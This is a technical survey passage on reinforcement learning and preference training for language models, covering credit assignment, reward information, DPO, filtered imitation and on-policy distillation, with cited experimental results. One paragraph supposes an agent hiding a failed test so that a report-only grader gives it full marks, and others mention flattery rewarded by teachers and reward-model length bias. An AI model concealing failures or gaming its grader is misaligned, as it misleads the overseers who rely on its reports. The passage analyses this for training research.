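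In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found a reason why dropping the value network does so little harm. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured the true chance of success at each step of a solution by generating 256 continuations from that point. For most of training, PPO's value network picked the best of five possible next steps about as often as chance would, even though it seemed well trained by the usual statistical measure. It also became less accurate further into a solution, where the text was less like what it had been trained on.

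### Restarting from the middle

Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the value network with more sampling. A language model can continue from any partial answer, so at each step in a solution they generated nine continuations and used their average score as the prediction. Every token in a step receives the same credit, which is the change in this average from the start of the step to its end.

Nine continuations give a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 17 percentage points if the true chance of success is 50%. But these errors are random and average out over training, whereas a value network can repeat the same mistake every time. With VinePPO, a 1.1-billion-parameter model reached PPO's best accuracy in about a ninth of the training steps and a third of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model took just over a third of the steps and two thirds of the time. Time fell less than steps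 because the extra sampling made each step slower. VinePPO also had higher test accuracy than leave-one-out and GRPO.

They also found that most steps in a solution hardly changed the chance of success. A method that gives all tokens the same credit therefore applies most of its update to text that had little effect on the result.

Together with the results from *Back to Basics*, this suggests that accurate credit helps on long reasoning problems, while inaccurate credit can be worse than none. However, the two studies used different tasks, and neither tested restarts on chat replies.

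### How much can one score teach?

The number of bits in a score limits what it can teach, however well training divides the credit. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and colleagues at that AI company published in 2025, makes the argument precise. In a REINFORCE update, everything except the advantage depends only on the policy and the answer it happened to write, so all the information about what the developer wants comes through the advantage. By the data-processing inequality,

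$$I(\text{update};\,\text{reward function}) \;\le\; H(\text{advantage})$$

where H is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to record the advantage. If a score is pass or fail and the pass rate is p, this is at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail score can carry 1 bit of information per answer at a pass rate of 50%, 0.08 bits at 1%, and none if the model never passes. A demonstration has a target at every token. Language models typically need about 1 bit per token to encode such data, so a 200-token example can carry around 200 bits, about 2,500 times as much as a pass-or-fail score at a 1% pass rate.

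Thinking Machines tested a consequence of this with LoRA, a method that freezes a model and trains a small set of added parameters. In their RL runs on one mathematics dataset, the model trained on about 320,000 answers, so it had to absorb at most about 320,000 bits. The smallest version of LoRA added 3 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model, and RL worked as well with it as when training every parameter. In SFT on large datasets, small versions ran out of capacity and did worse than training every parameter.

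RL also needs more compute per score. The essay *bits per sample* defines learning efficiency as samples per unit of compute multiplied by the bits in each sample. For most of training, RL does worse than supervised learning on both measures.

But some bits are more useful than others. Most of the 200 bits in a demonstration specify its exact wording, which a model can memorise without learning when to be honest, while a score's single bit concerns the quality the developer wants to change. If a pretrained model can already give both honest and flattering replies, it may need very little information to learn which to give. Schulman and colleagues note that their estimate for supervised data measures memorisation, and so overstates how much a model needs to absorb to generalise.

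The bound also covers only policy gradients with one score per answer. An agent that learned to predict the results of its own actions could get far more information from each attempt. A reward model's graded score can carry more than one bit, though its information about people's preferences still comes from the comparisons it was trained on. A similar limit applies to DPO, because a label on a pair of answers carries at most one bit about which is better.

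Developers can sometimes get a more informative score from the same sample, for example by using the probability-based reward from the previous section. If a model's reasoning leaves it with a 30% chance of giving the correct answer, the reasoning scores 0.3 instead of 0 or 1. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that this gives the same average reward with less noise.

### Scoring the steps

Another way to provide more information is to score each step of an answer (process supervision) instead of only the result (outcome supervision). In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people check every line of model-written mathematics solutions and trained a verifier on their judgements. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over checking only final answers at about 8%. The verifier chose among finished solutions, so the result shows that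 training on step labels produces a better verifier, but not that it improves RL.

Human labels for every step are expensive. Math-Shepherd, one of the methods Zhang reviews, generates several continuations from each step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. For text without a correct answer, RED estimates each token's contribution from the internal representations of an existing reward model. Zhang cautions that such estimates are predictions of credit, and that researchers should test them by changing the step and seeing how the outcome changes.

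If training adds up the step scores, a model can raise its total by writing many safe but useless steps. A solution with ten steps that score 0.9 each and a wrong step that scores 0.1 gets 9.1, while a correct solution with three steps that score 0.9 each gets only 2.7. A method called PURE uses the lowest step score instead, so the first solution gets 0.1 and the second gets 0.9.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that another natural choice, rewarding each step with the chance of success after it, can fail. Suppose a model can answer a question by guessing, which works 70% of the time, or by checking a source. It currently completes the check properly 10% of the time, but could learn to do so every time. It chooses each method equally often, so its overall success rate is 40%.

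| | Chance of success after each step | Total | Change in the chance at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, then write it out | 0.7, 0.7 | 1.4 | +0.3, 0 | 0.3 |
| Start the check, then complete it | 0.1, 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.3, +0.9 | 0.6 |

Rewarding each step for the change in the chance of success favours the check, which is the better strategy, whereas rewarding the chance itself favours guessing. Jia and colleagues proved that this change is a valid step reward no matter which policy's success rates are used to calculate it. PPO and VinePPO assign credits of this form.

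### Are step scores necessary?

Their main theorem concerns how much data each kind of supervision needs. Suppose a dataset contains attempts at a task with H steps and only a total score for each. A developer can train a reward model to give every step a score so that the totals match. Jia and colleagues showed that, for any policy π, the error in its predicted total is at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log|\mathcal{R}|}{n}}$$

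where n is the number of attempts, |R| is the number of reward models under consideration, and C is a coverage coefficient. C limits how many times more likely π is than the data to reach any particular situation and take any particular action there.

Given the same coverage, outcome scores need at most polynomially more data than step scores as tasks get longer. C compares π with the data at single steps, and the difference over a whole sequence can be far larger. If π is twice as likely as the data to take the right action at each of 20 steps, it is about a million times more likely to complete the whole sequence. Learning from totals doesn't need data in proportion to that ratio, because different attempts pass through the same situations. If many attempts reach a situation by different routes, and the predicted totals are right for nearly all of them, the predictions for what came before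 and after it can't vary much.

That is less reassuring for language models than it sounds. If each token is an action and the situation is all the text so far, two answers never share a situation again once they differ. C then becomes as large as the coefficient for whole answers, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis of DPO. Step scores depend on the same coverage, so neither kind of supervision gets a useful guarantee. "Polynomially more" data can also be a lot, since doubling the number of steps in this bound multiplies the required data by eight.

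The theorem concerns the information in outcome scores, not any particular training algorithm. Outcome scores may contain enough information to learn from even if GRPO, which spreads each score evenly over the answer, learns from it slowly. VinePPO's gains are consistent with this, since it uses only outcome scores and assigns credit more finely by drawing extra samples.

### Credit inside DPO

DPO also starts from one label for a whole answer, and each update gives the same weight to all of that answer's tokens. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that the trained policy can nevertheless contain separate credit for each token. An answer's implicit reward is a sum over its tokens, and for the ideal policy each term is

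$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\star(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} \;=\; r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Here r_t is any reward given at that token, usually zero until the end, and V is the best achievable future reward, including the KL penalty. PPO tries to estimate the same kind of credit. In the example with β = 1, "However" gets +0.29, "Great" gets −0.41, and a token that changes nothing gets zero.

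To see whether a real model learns this, they trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on summaries, then edited a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The implicit rewards changed at the false words and stayed about the same elsewhere. In a separate test, searching for continuations with high probability under the trained policy raised win rates by 10% to 15% when they kept five candidates at a time. With more candidates, the answers became very long and the win rate fell.

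They describe the evidence on credit as qualitative, and a few examples can't show how often the model finds the right words. The formula also holds only for the ideal policy, which DPO may not reach on answers the data cover poorly. The earlier finding that implicit rewards transfer badly to paraphrases is another reason for caution. Still, a model that has learned roughly the right credit could help train others, and *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) uses a DPO-trained model to estimate which tokens matter.

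### When finer credit matters for alignment

For short chat replies, one score is probably enough. Tone, helpfulness and willingness to refuse depend on the whole reply, so most of its tokens should get some of the credit. Results from *Back to Basics* support this, at least for replies of a few dozen tokens.

A fault in a single sentence is harder to correct. If a 200-token reply contains one invented fact and scores 0, the update makes the correct sentences less likely too. Averaging over many replies will fix this only if the model also writes similar replies without the invented fact. If invented facts usually come with a confident tone, training will also make that tone less likely, even though nobody meant to score it.

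One remedy is to have a labeller correct the faulty sentence and then train with DPO on the edited and original replies. Everything before the edit is identical in both, so its gradients cancel exactly and the update starts where the replies differ. But DPO can lower the probability of both replies when they are nearly identical, so developers should check that the corrected version is becoming more likely. Another option is to restart the model just before the faulty sentence, sample several replacements and score those. A stronger model could also grade every token the policy writes.

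A single score is weakest on long agent tasks. Zhang writes that hard mathematics problems typically take 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, while agent tasks take 100,000 to 500,000 tokens over 10 to 100 or more turns. If a task fails because of a wrong command at turn 3, the dozens of sensible actions that follow get the same penalty as the mistake. Zhang cites experiments in which PPO with one score per task failed to learn tasks with many turns, while a method that assigned credit to separate turns succeeded.

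Restarts are also harder for agents, because restoring the text doesn't restore the files, databases and websites the agent has changed, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. The transcript may not be enough to assign credit either. Zhang proves that when the outcome depends on something the transcript doesn't record, even unlimited transcripts may not be enough to determine whether an action helped or hurt. To assign credit reliably to an agent's actions, developers therefore need test environments they can save and restore, or direct checks on particular actions, such as comparing the agent's final report with the test log.

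However, assigning credit more precisely can't correct a bad score. Suppose an agent hides a failed test and the grader, who sees only the report, gives it full marks. Training with one score for the whole task reinforces the concealment along with hundreds of ordinary actions. Restarting the task from intermediate steps to measure how each one affects the score would reinforce the concealment in particular, because hiding the failure raised the score.

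## Can sampling help without policy gradients?

In policy-gradient RL, the policy learns from its own answers, each answer gets a score, and the update makes answers that score below the baseline less likely. Other methods leave out one of these features or combine them through a different loss, so comparing the methods can show where the benefit comes from.

### Training on the answers that pass

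In filtered imitation, the developer samples several answers to each prompt from the policy, scores them with a checker, and runs SFT on the best ones. The rest are discarded, so training doesn't directly push the policy away from bad answers. Researchers call this rejection sampling or RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), and they call it expert iteration when they repeat the cycle with the improved policy.

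If every answer either passes (r = 1) or fails (r = 0), and p is the pass rate, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] \;=\; p\;\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\, r=1\big]$$

The left side is the REINFORCE gradient without a baseline. The average on the right covers only passing answers, so it is the SFT gradient on the filtered data. A developer who keeps every passing answer gets more examples from prompts with a higher p, which supplies the remaining factor of p. Filtered imitation is therefore policy-gradient RL with a 0-or-1 reward and no negative updates. The match holds only for the first gradient step after sampling, because later steps train on answers from a slightly older policy.

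*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that the factor p favours easy prompts. With eight samples per prompt, a prompt the model passes 90% of the time supplies about seven examples, while one it passes 5% of the time usually supplies none. A variant called STaR addresses this by giving the model the correct answer to a hard problem and asking for reasoning that leads to it.

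A single round of filtering also keeps mediocre behaviour that sometimes passes. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two levers, one that always pays out and one that pays out half the time. If the data come from someone who pulls both equally often, the better lever accounts for two thirds of the successes. A model trained on those successes pulls the better lever two thirds of the time, so it wins on 5/6 of its pulls on average, when it could win on all of them.

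Expert iteration fixes this without negative updates. If the model pulls the levers again and trains on the new successes, the odds in favour of the better lever double from 2:1 to 4:1, and another round doubles them to 8:1. In general, if each round fits its data perfectly, k rounds multiply an answer's original probability by its pass rate to the power k, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The result is the ideal policy of the RLHF objective when the score is the logarithm of the pass rate and β is 1/k, so more rounds have the same effect as a weaker KL penalty.

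### What the negative updates add

Subtracting a baseline from the reward introduces negative updates but leaves the average policy gradient on fresh samples unchanged. In the two-reply example with a 20% chance of honesty, the average gradient on the honest reply's logit is 0.16 without a baseline. With a baseline of 0.2, raising honest replies contributes 0.128 and lowering flattering ones contributes 0.032, for the same total of 0.16.

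In practice, though, training uses small batches and takes several gradient steps on each. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters by training two models on mathematics problems. The RAFT and GRPO runs sampled four answers per problem. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks.

| Method | Answers it learns from | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
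|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | correct | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | correct | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | correct and incorrect | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | correct and incorrect | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | correct and incorrect | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ corrects for the policy changing between sampling and training by adding PPO's probability ratios and clipping to RAFT. With that correction, training on correct answers alone came within a point of GRPO on both models. Adding the ratios without clipping gave worse results than plain RAFT.

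Some negative updates made REINFORCE worse. In this experiment it had no baseline and scored wrong answers −1, so when all four answers to a problem were wrong, it made all of them less likely without making a better answer more likely. GRPO gives such answers an advantage of zero. When Xiong and colleagues made REINFORCE skip every problem whose answers were all right or all wrong, it reached 56.4% and 28.5%, slightly above GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores made little difference.

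Learning from mistakes did help later in training. RAFT improved faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 iterations, but its answers lost variety faster, and GRPO overtook it.

A baseline also helps when most answers already pass, because answers that score the same as the rest of their group cause no update. Filtered imitation keeps nearly all of the answers and trains on each at full strength, including its incidental wording. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, describes an extreme case with no filtering, in which Qwen3-32B was trained by SFT on its own answers. The average gradient should be zero, yet the model became worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The proposed explanation is that each batch differs by chance from the policy's true distribution, and the errors accumulate as the policy drifts away from the model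 that wrote the data.

The difference between filtered imitation and negative updates matters when misconduct is rare. If 1% of replies are harmful, filtered imitation removes them from the training data, so the model can learn to avoid them only from a slight drop in how often they appear. A negative update directly lowers the probability of a harmful reply when one is sampled.

### Reweighting the examples

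Some researchers have tried to get the benefits of RL from a fixed dataset by changing how much each example counts. Qin and Springenberg start from the expected reward, rewritten as an average over answers from a reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,r\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r\log\pi_\theta\big] + \text{constant}$$

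The inequality holds because any positive number z is at least 1 + log z. With 0-or-1 rewards, the right side is the SFT objective on the filtered data, so SFT maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound is exact when the policy equals the reference model and loosens as the two diverge. If an answer becomes ten times more likely, its contribution to the expected reward grows tenfold, but its term in the bound grows only by a factor of 1 + log 10, or about 3.3. If the answer becomes ten times less likely, its contribution falls to 0.1 times its original value, but the bound's term falls to −1.3 times. SFT therefore puts too much weight on preserving every kind of answer in the data, including pulls of the worse lever.

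Their remedy, importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), multiplies each example's loss by the ratio of the example's probability under a recent copy of the policy to its probability under the reference model. If the copy is fully up to date, the gradient equals the policy gradient, estimated from old data. In the lever example, the weights shift towards the better lever until the model always pulls it. The weights can become extreme for long answers, since making each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely multiplies the answer's probability by about 21,000. The method therefore has to clip or smooth them.

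Qin and Springenberg trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated reasoning examples. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, iw-SFT scored 66.7% and ordinary SFT 56.7%, a difference of three problems out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, iw-SFT scored 64.1% and ordinary SFT 60.6%. Another model had written the examples and its probabilities were unavailable, so the researchers used their starting model as the reference, which means the experiment follows the theory less closely.

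*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou et al., 2025) proposes a different weight. It writes the SFT gradient as a policy gradient in which the model earns a reward only for reproducing the example exactly, and the reward is 1 divided by the example's probability. The same factor separated the SFT gradient from the expected policy gradient in the two-reply table. The paper's method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels this factor by multiplying each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token.

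On five mathematics benchmarks, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with SFT and to 31.6% with DFT. Trained on its own correct answers, the model reached 35.4% with DFT and 24.0% with plain rejection sampling, compared with 28.7% with PPO and 32.0% with GRPO. This suggests that some of RL's advantage over SFT on mathematics comes from not forcing the model to copy tokens to which it assigns low probability.

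The theory explains this result less well than it seems to, because its derivation weights whole answers. That version left accuracy at 15.8%, and only the token-by-token version worked. DFT also removes SFT's main strength, its large gradient on behavior the model rarely shows. When the model has a 0.1% chance of being honest, DFT shrinks an honest example's gradient from 0.999 to about 0.001. On questions about facts, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) also found DFT unstable on some tasks. For alignment, DFT gives some protection against careless examples, but it is a poor way to teach behavior the model almost never shows.

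The demonstrations can also provide a score for the model's own answers. *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) sampled eight answers per prompt and used a text-embedding network to score how close each was in meaning to the human answer. After RL on these scores, Qwen2.5-7B won 26.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 21.0% after SFT on the same data and 30.7% after SFT followed by RL. The embedding network adds information about which texts are similar, so the gain over SFT may not come entirely from sampling.

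### Fresh pairs for DPO

Online DPO uses all three ingredients without a policy gradient because it trains on pairs of better and worse answers from the current policy. Lanchantin and colleagues compared it with GRPO and with versions of DPO that sample answers from a copy of the policy, which they updated less often or never.

Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, each pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer, and the trainer skipped problems that didn't have both. For chat, a reward model scored answers to 1,000 real user prompts, and each pair contained the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics tests and scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o.

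| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new writer every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | too unstable | too unstable |
| DPO, new writer every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new writer every 5 steps | not reported | not reported | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
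| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The offline pairs also came from the starting model, so every method learned from the model's own answers. The large gap between offline DPO and the rest comes from refreshing those answers as the policy changes, and occasional refreshing was nearly as good as refreshing at every step. Occasional refreshing also lets many machines generate answers in parallel while training continues. In some runs the researchers updated the reference model along with the policy, which lets the policy move further from its starting point and may account for part of the gain.

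The similar scores for online DPO and GRPO are less surprising once we compare their updates. If a group contains one right and one wrong answer, GRPO in the form used here gives them advantages of ½ and −½:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

DPO's first update on the same pair is this expression multiplied by β. The methods diverge later because DPO gives less weight to pairs the policy already ranks correctly, but updating the reference model resets that weight to its starting value. Online DPO therefore often moves the policy in almost the same direction as a policy gradient would, without using the policy-gradient formula. Combining the two losses made no substantial difference on mathematics.

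The choice of score mattered more than the choice of loss. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. The chat runs also tended to produce longer answers because the reward model gave them higher scores. Training on both chat and math prompts gave 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2.

### A teacher that grades every token

On-policy distillation replaces the single score with a grade for each token. The student writes an answer, and a stronger model, the teacher, reads it and computes how likely it would have been to choose each token at that point. The token's grade is

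$$A_t = \log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Suppose the student opens its reply to the business plan with "Great" 80% of the time and "However" 20% of the time, while the teacher would use them 10% and 90% of the time. "Great" then gets a grade of −2.1 and "However" gets +1.5. The average grade over the student's choices is the negative of the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher, so raising it brings the student closer to the teacher. In one example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as ordinary arithmetic. The teacher's grades were lowest where the wrong reasoning began. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed predictably from the preceding text.

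Thinking Machines Lab first used SFT to train Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 examples, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised this to 70% in about 150 steps. Extrapolating from the SFT results, the researchers estimated that SFT would need about 2 million examples to reach 70%. This would take 9 times as much compute as distillation if the examples already existed, and about 30 times as much if they had to be generated by the teacher model. The researchers also cite the Qwen team's figures, in which RL reached 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours and distillation reached 74.4% after 1,800.

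Thinking Machines Lab also trained a model with RL, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the model it had started from. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for RL, and used 50 to 100 times less compute, not counting the compute needed to produce the teacher. The lab concludes that RL uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, and that copying the strategy takes much less compute than finding it. Developers also use this method to merge separately trained specialists into one model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten such specialists, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

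On-policy distillation can transfer habits as well as skills. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes an experiment in which a student learned its teacher's shorter reasoning without any score for the task itself, and its performance did not fall. But a student also copies its teacher's faults, and a teacher that flatters will give flattery high grades. Grading one token at a time can also be brittle on long tasks, according to a paper summarised in *On Policy Distillation* (2026).

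Thinking Machines Lab used policy-gradient code for these experiments, with the grade as each token's advantage, but the method doesn't require policy gradients. Given the text the student has written so far, the divergence between its next-token distribution and the teacher's is a smooth function of the student's parameters, so ordinary backpropagation can reduce it.

### The model as its own teacher

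*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses this direct approach without a stronger model. The teacher is the same model as the student, with an example answer added to its prompt. The student receives only the question and writes an answer, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. In a related method, SDPO, the teacher receives error messages instead of an example, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026).

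The method depends on the model judging its own text better when it has the example. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right software tool 42% of the time without the example and 100% with it. A perfect score is unsurprising when the example contains the answer, but the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found the reasoning valid in all of them. The teacher stayed closer to the original model than a model trained with SFT did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26.

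Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reducing the reverse KL divergence to this teacher is equivalent to RL with a reward equal to the log-probability that the example adds to an answer. The forward KL worked better in practice, so the proof doesn't describe their best version. That version is closer to SFT. It trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities at every position, but on text the student wrote.

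Self-distillation was better than SFT at teaching the model about events after its training data ended. After self-distillation, the model correctly answered 89% of questions about Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, compared with 80% after SFT. On questions that required using the new facts indirectly, it scored 98%, compared with 80% for SFT. Self-distillation also helped a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, learn from medical examples that gave answers without the reasoning behind them. It raised accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7%, whereas SFT lowered it to 23.5% and made the model reason less.

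The student did better when trained on answers written by the teacher than with SFT on the original examples, and better still when the same teacher graded the student's own answers. The gain therefore comes partly from the teacher and partly from training on the student's own text.

Self-distillation uses about 2.5 times as much compute as SFT and takes about four times as long. It did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, which learned too little from examples in its prompt, but beat it by 4 points at 7 billion parameters and 7 points at 14 billion. Student models sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text" even when there was no text. Shenfeld and colleagues also had difficulty teaching a model to reason step by step if it didn't already, which suggests that the method is better at adjusting existing behavior than at teaching very different behavior.

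### How much depends on the policy gradient

Three comparisons come close to changing one ingredient at a time:

| What changes | Comparison | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Refreshing the answers | Online DPO minus offline DPO | +5.0 on Math500, +23.4 on AlpacaEval 2 |
| Learning from wrong answers | GRPO minus RAFT++ | +0.2 for Qwen, +0.8 for Llama |
| The formula for the update | GRPO minus online DPO | −0.6 on Math500, −3.7 on AlpacaEval 2, +3.9 on Arena-Hard |

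A policy gradient was not necessary in these experiments. Most of the improvement came from fresh answers and a way to tell good ones from bad, which several losses could use. But RAFT++ and online DPO perform much like policy gradients partly because their updates are so similar. In *Q&A 3*, Lambert acknowledges the shared mathematics but still considers learning from the model's own mistakes a major difference between RL and SFT, and he thinks both stages are unavoidable for now.

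The models in the table have at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the tests are mathematics problems with a single right answer. Filtered imitation suits these tests because each answer either passes or fails. If a reward model rates replies on a continuous scale, the developer must choose a cutoff, and training then ignores how much better one kept reply is than another. Policy gradients use those differences. Distillation also avoids the cutoff, but it needs a teacher that already behaves well, or an example good enough to turn the model into such a teacher.

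## Which method does best in direct comparisons?

Methods that train a model on its own answers, scored during training, usually beat DPO on stored preference pairs, but sometimes by only a point or two. Changing the preference data or the training settings can make a much larger difference. In many of these comparisons, a reward model or another language model judges the answers in place of people, so a method can win by producing answers that the judging model scores highly, even if people would not prefer them.

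### PPO and DPO on the same preferences

Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 170,000 comparisons between assistant replies. A reward model not used in training scored the results, and GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the SFT model.

| Training | Reward score | Wins against SFT | Losses against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | – | – |
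| DPO | 0.611 | 53% | 16% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 54% | 13% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58% | 13% |

In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, PPO won 42%, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties. Iterative DPO closed about 60% of the gap in reward score between DPO and PPO. Most of PPO's advantage here therefore came from fresh answers and a separate judge, which DPO-style methods can also use.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models with each method on the same preference comparisons from five datasets. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT version of Llama 2, and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks of skills such as coding, truthfulness and following instructions. PPO scored higher than DPO with every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and 0.7 on average.

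That average combines gains and losses. PPO scored 2.5 points lower than DPO on truthfulness, but 2.9 higher on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, perhaps because PPO models more often wrote out their reasoning. Its 2.3-point lead on safety comes from one dataset of volunteers' votes on the Chatbot Arena platform, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, DPO was slightly safer on average.

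### The data and the reward model

The choice of preference data mattered much more than the choice between PPO and DPO. When Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on 14 datasets, its average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, while the SFT model scored 56.8. The lowest score came from training on a set of Chatbot Arena votes, which cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, apparently because the volunteers preferred more toxic answers. But even among the best human-labelled, web and synthetic datasets, average scores differed by about 3 points, more than four times PPO's average lead over DPO.

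The best dataset, UltraFeedback, is synthetic and rates each answer on several separate qualities. The scores at each stage of training on it show where the improvements came from:

| Stage | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, pretrained only | 37.0 | 30.7 | 32.7 | not reported |
| After SFT | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 44.2 |
| SFT, then DPO | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 52.8 |
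| SFT, then PPO | 52.0 | 47.7 | 71.5 | 54.4 |
| SFT, then PPO with a larger reward model | 53.9 | 47.3 | 72.3 | 55.8 |

SFT accounts for most of the improvement in reasoning and coding. Preference training has its largest effects on truthfulness and instruction following, where DPO adds 12.7 and 8.6 points to the SFT scores. Using PPO instead of DPO adds another 2.2 and 1.6 points.

The last row uses a reward model with 70 billion parameters, over five times the policy's size. A reward model that large has knowledge from its own pretraining that isn't in the comparisons, and DPO on a small model can't use it. With Llama 3 8B as the starting model, PPO beat DPO by 0.8 points when the reward model had 8 billion parameters and by 1.7 when it had 70 billion, so about half of the larger lead came from the larger reward model.

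A better reward model didn't always produce a much better policy, though. When the reward models picked the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, the 70-billion-parameter one raised scores by 10.3 points and the 13-billion-parameter one by 5.8. After PPO training, the 13-billion-parameter policy averaged 62.8 with the larger reward model and 62.2 with the smaller one, and most of that difference came from a jump in grade-school mathematics.

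Some developers now use a judge that is independent of the dataset's own labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes only the prompts from HH-RLHF and uses an existing open reward model to score the policy's answers. If a policy trained this way beat one trained with DPO on the HH-RLHF labels, the result would mostly reflect the judge's other training data. The reward model also had trouble scoring answers reliably when the developers tried prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, and the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions.

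### When only the source of the answers differs

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the IPO loss for both online and offline training to isolate the effect of where the answers come from. In the offline runs, the policy trained on stored pairs of answers. In the online runs, it wrote new pairs throughout training, and a preference model chose the better answer in each.

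An 11-billion-parameter model served as a proxy for human preferences. It relabelled four datasets of summaries and conversations and later evaluated the trained policies. The policy and the preference model used in online training each had 770 million parameters, and the preference model learned from the same relabelled pairs as the offline policy. Online training therefore did not have the advantage of a larger preference model.

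Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, so that neither method could gain an advantage just by moving further from that model. Online training generally won more comparisons at the same divergence, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The gap was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the Chatbot Arena and harmlessness data. The researchers tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths for the offline method but only one setting for the online method, so unequal tuning can't explain the online advantage.

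They then saved every pair from an online run and trained an offline policy on them in random order. This policy was trained on the same answers and labels as the online one, yet on three of the four datasets it did little better than an ordinary offline policy. Light shuffling did no harm, which fits the earlier finding that DPO works well when developers refresh the answers only occasionally. These results suggest that pairs are most useful while they resemble what the policy currently writes.

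Offline training improved the SFT model only slightly even when both answers in each pair came from a finished online policy, which wrote far better than the SFT model. Pairs written by a policy close to the starting model worked better. A developer who buys pairs of excellent answers from a stronger model may therefore gain less than one who labels more ordinary answers from the model being trained.

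### Does the ranking hold for larger models?

Tang and colleagues found that larger policies did not remove the online advantage, but other rankings change with model size. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in about 240 runs. All the methods used the same software and shared most settings. The task was grade-school mathematics, so the results measure correctness and provide little direct evidence about human preference. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K test.

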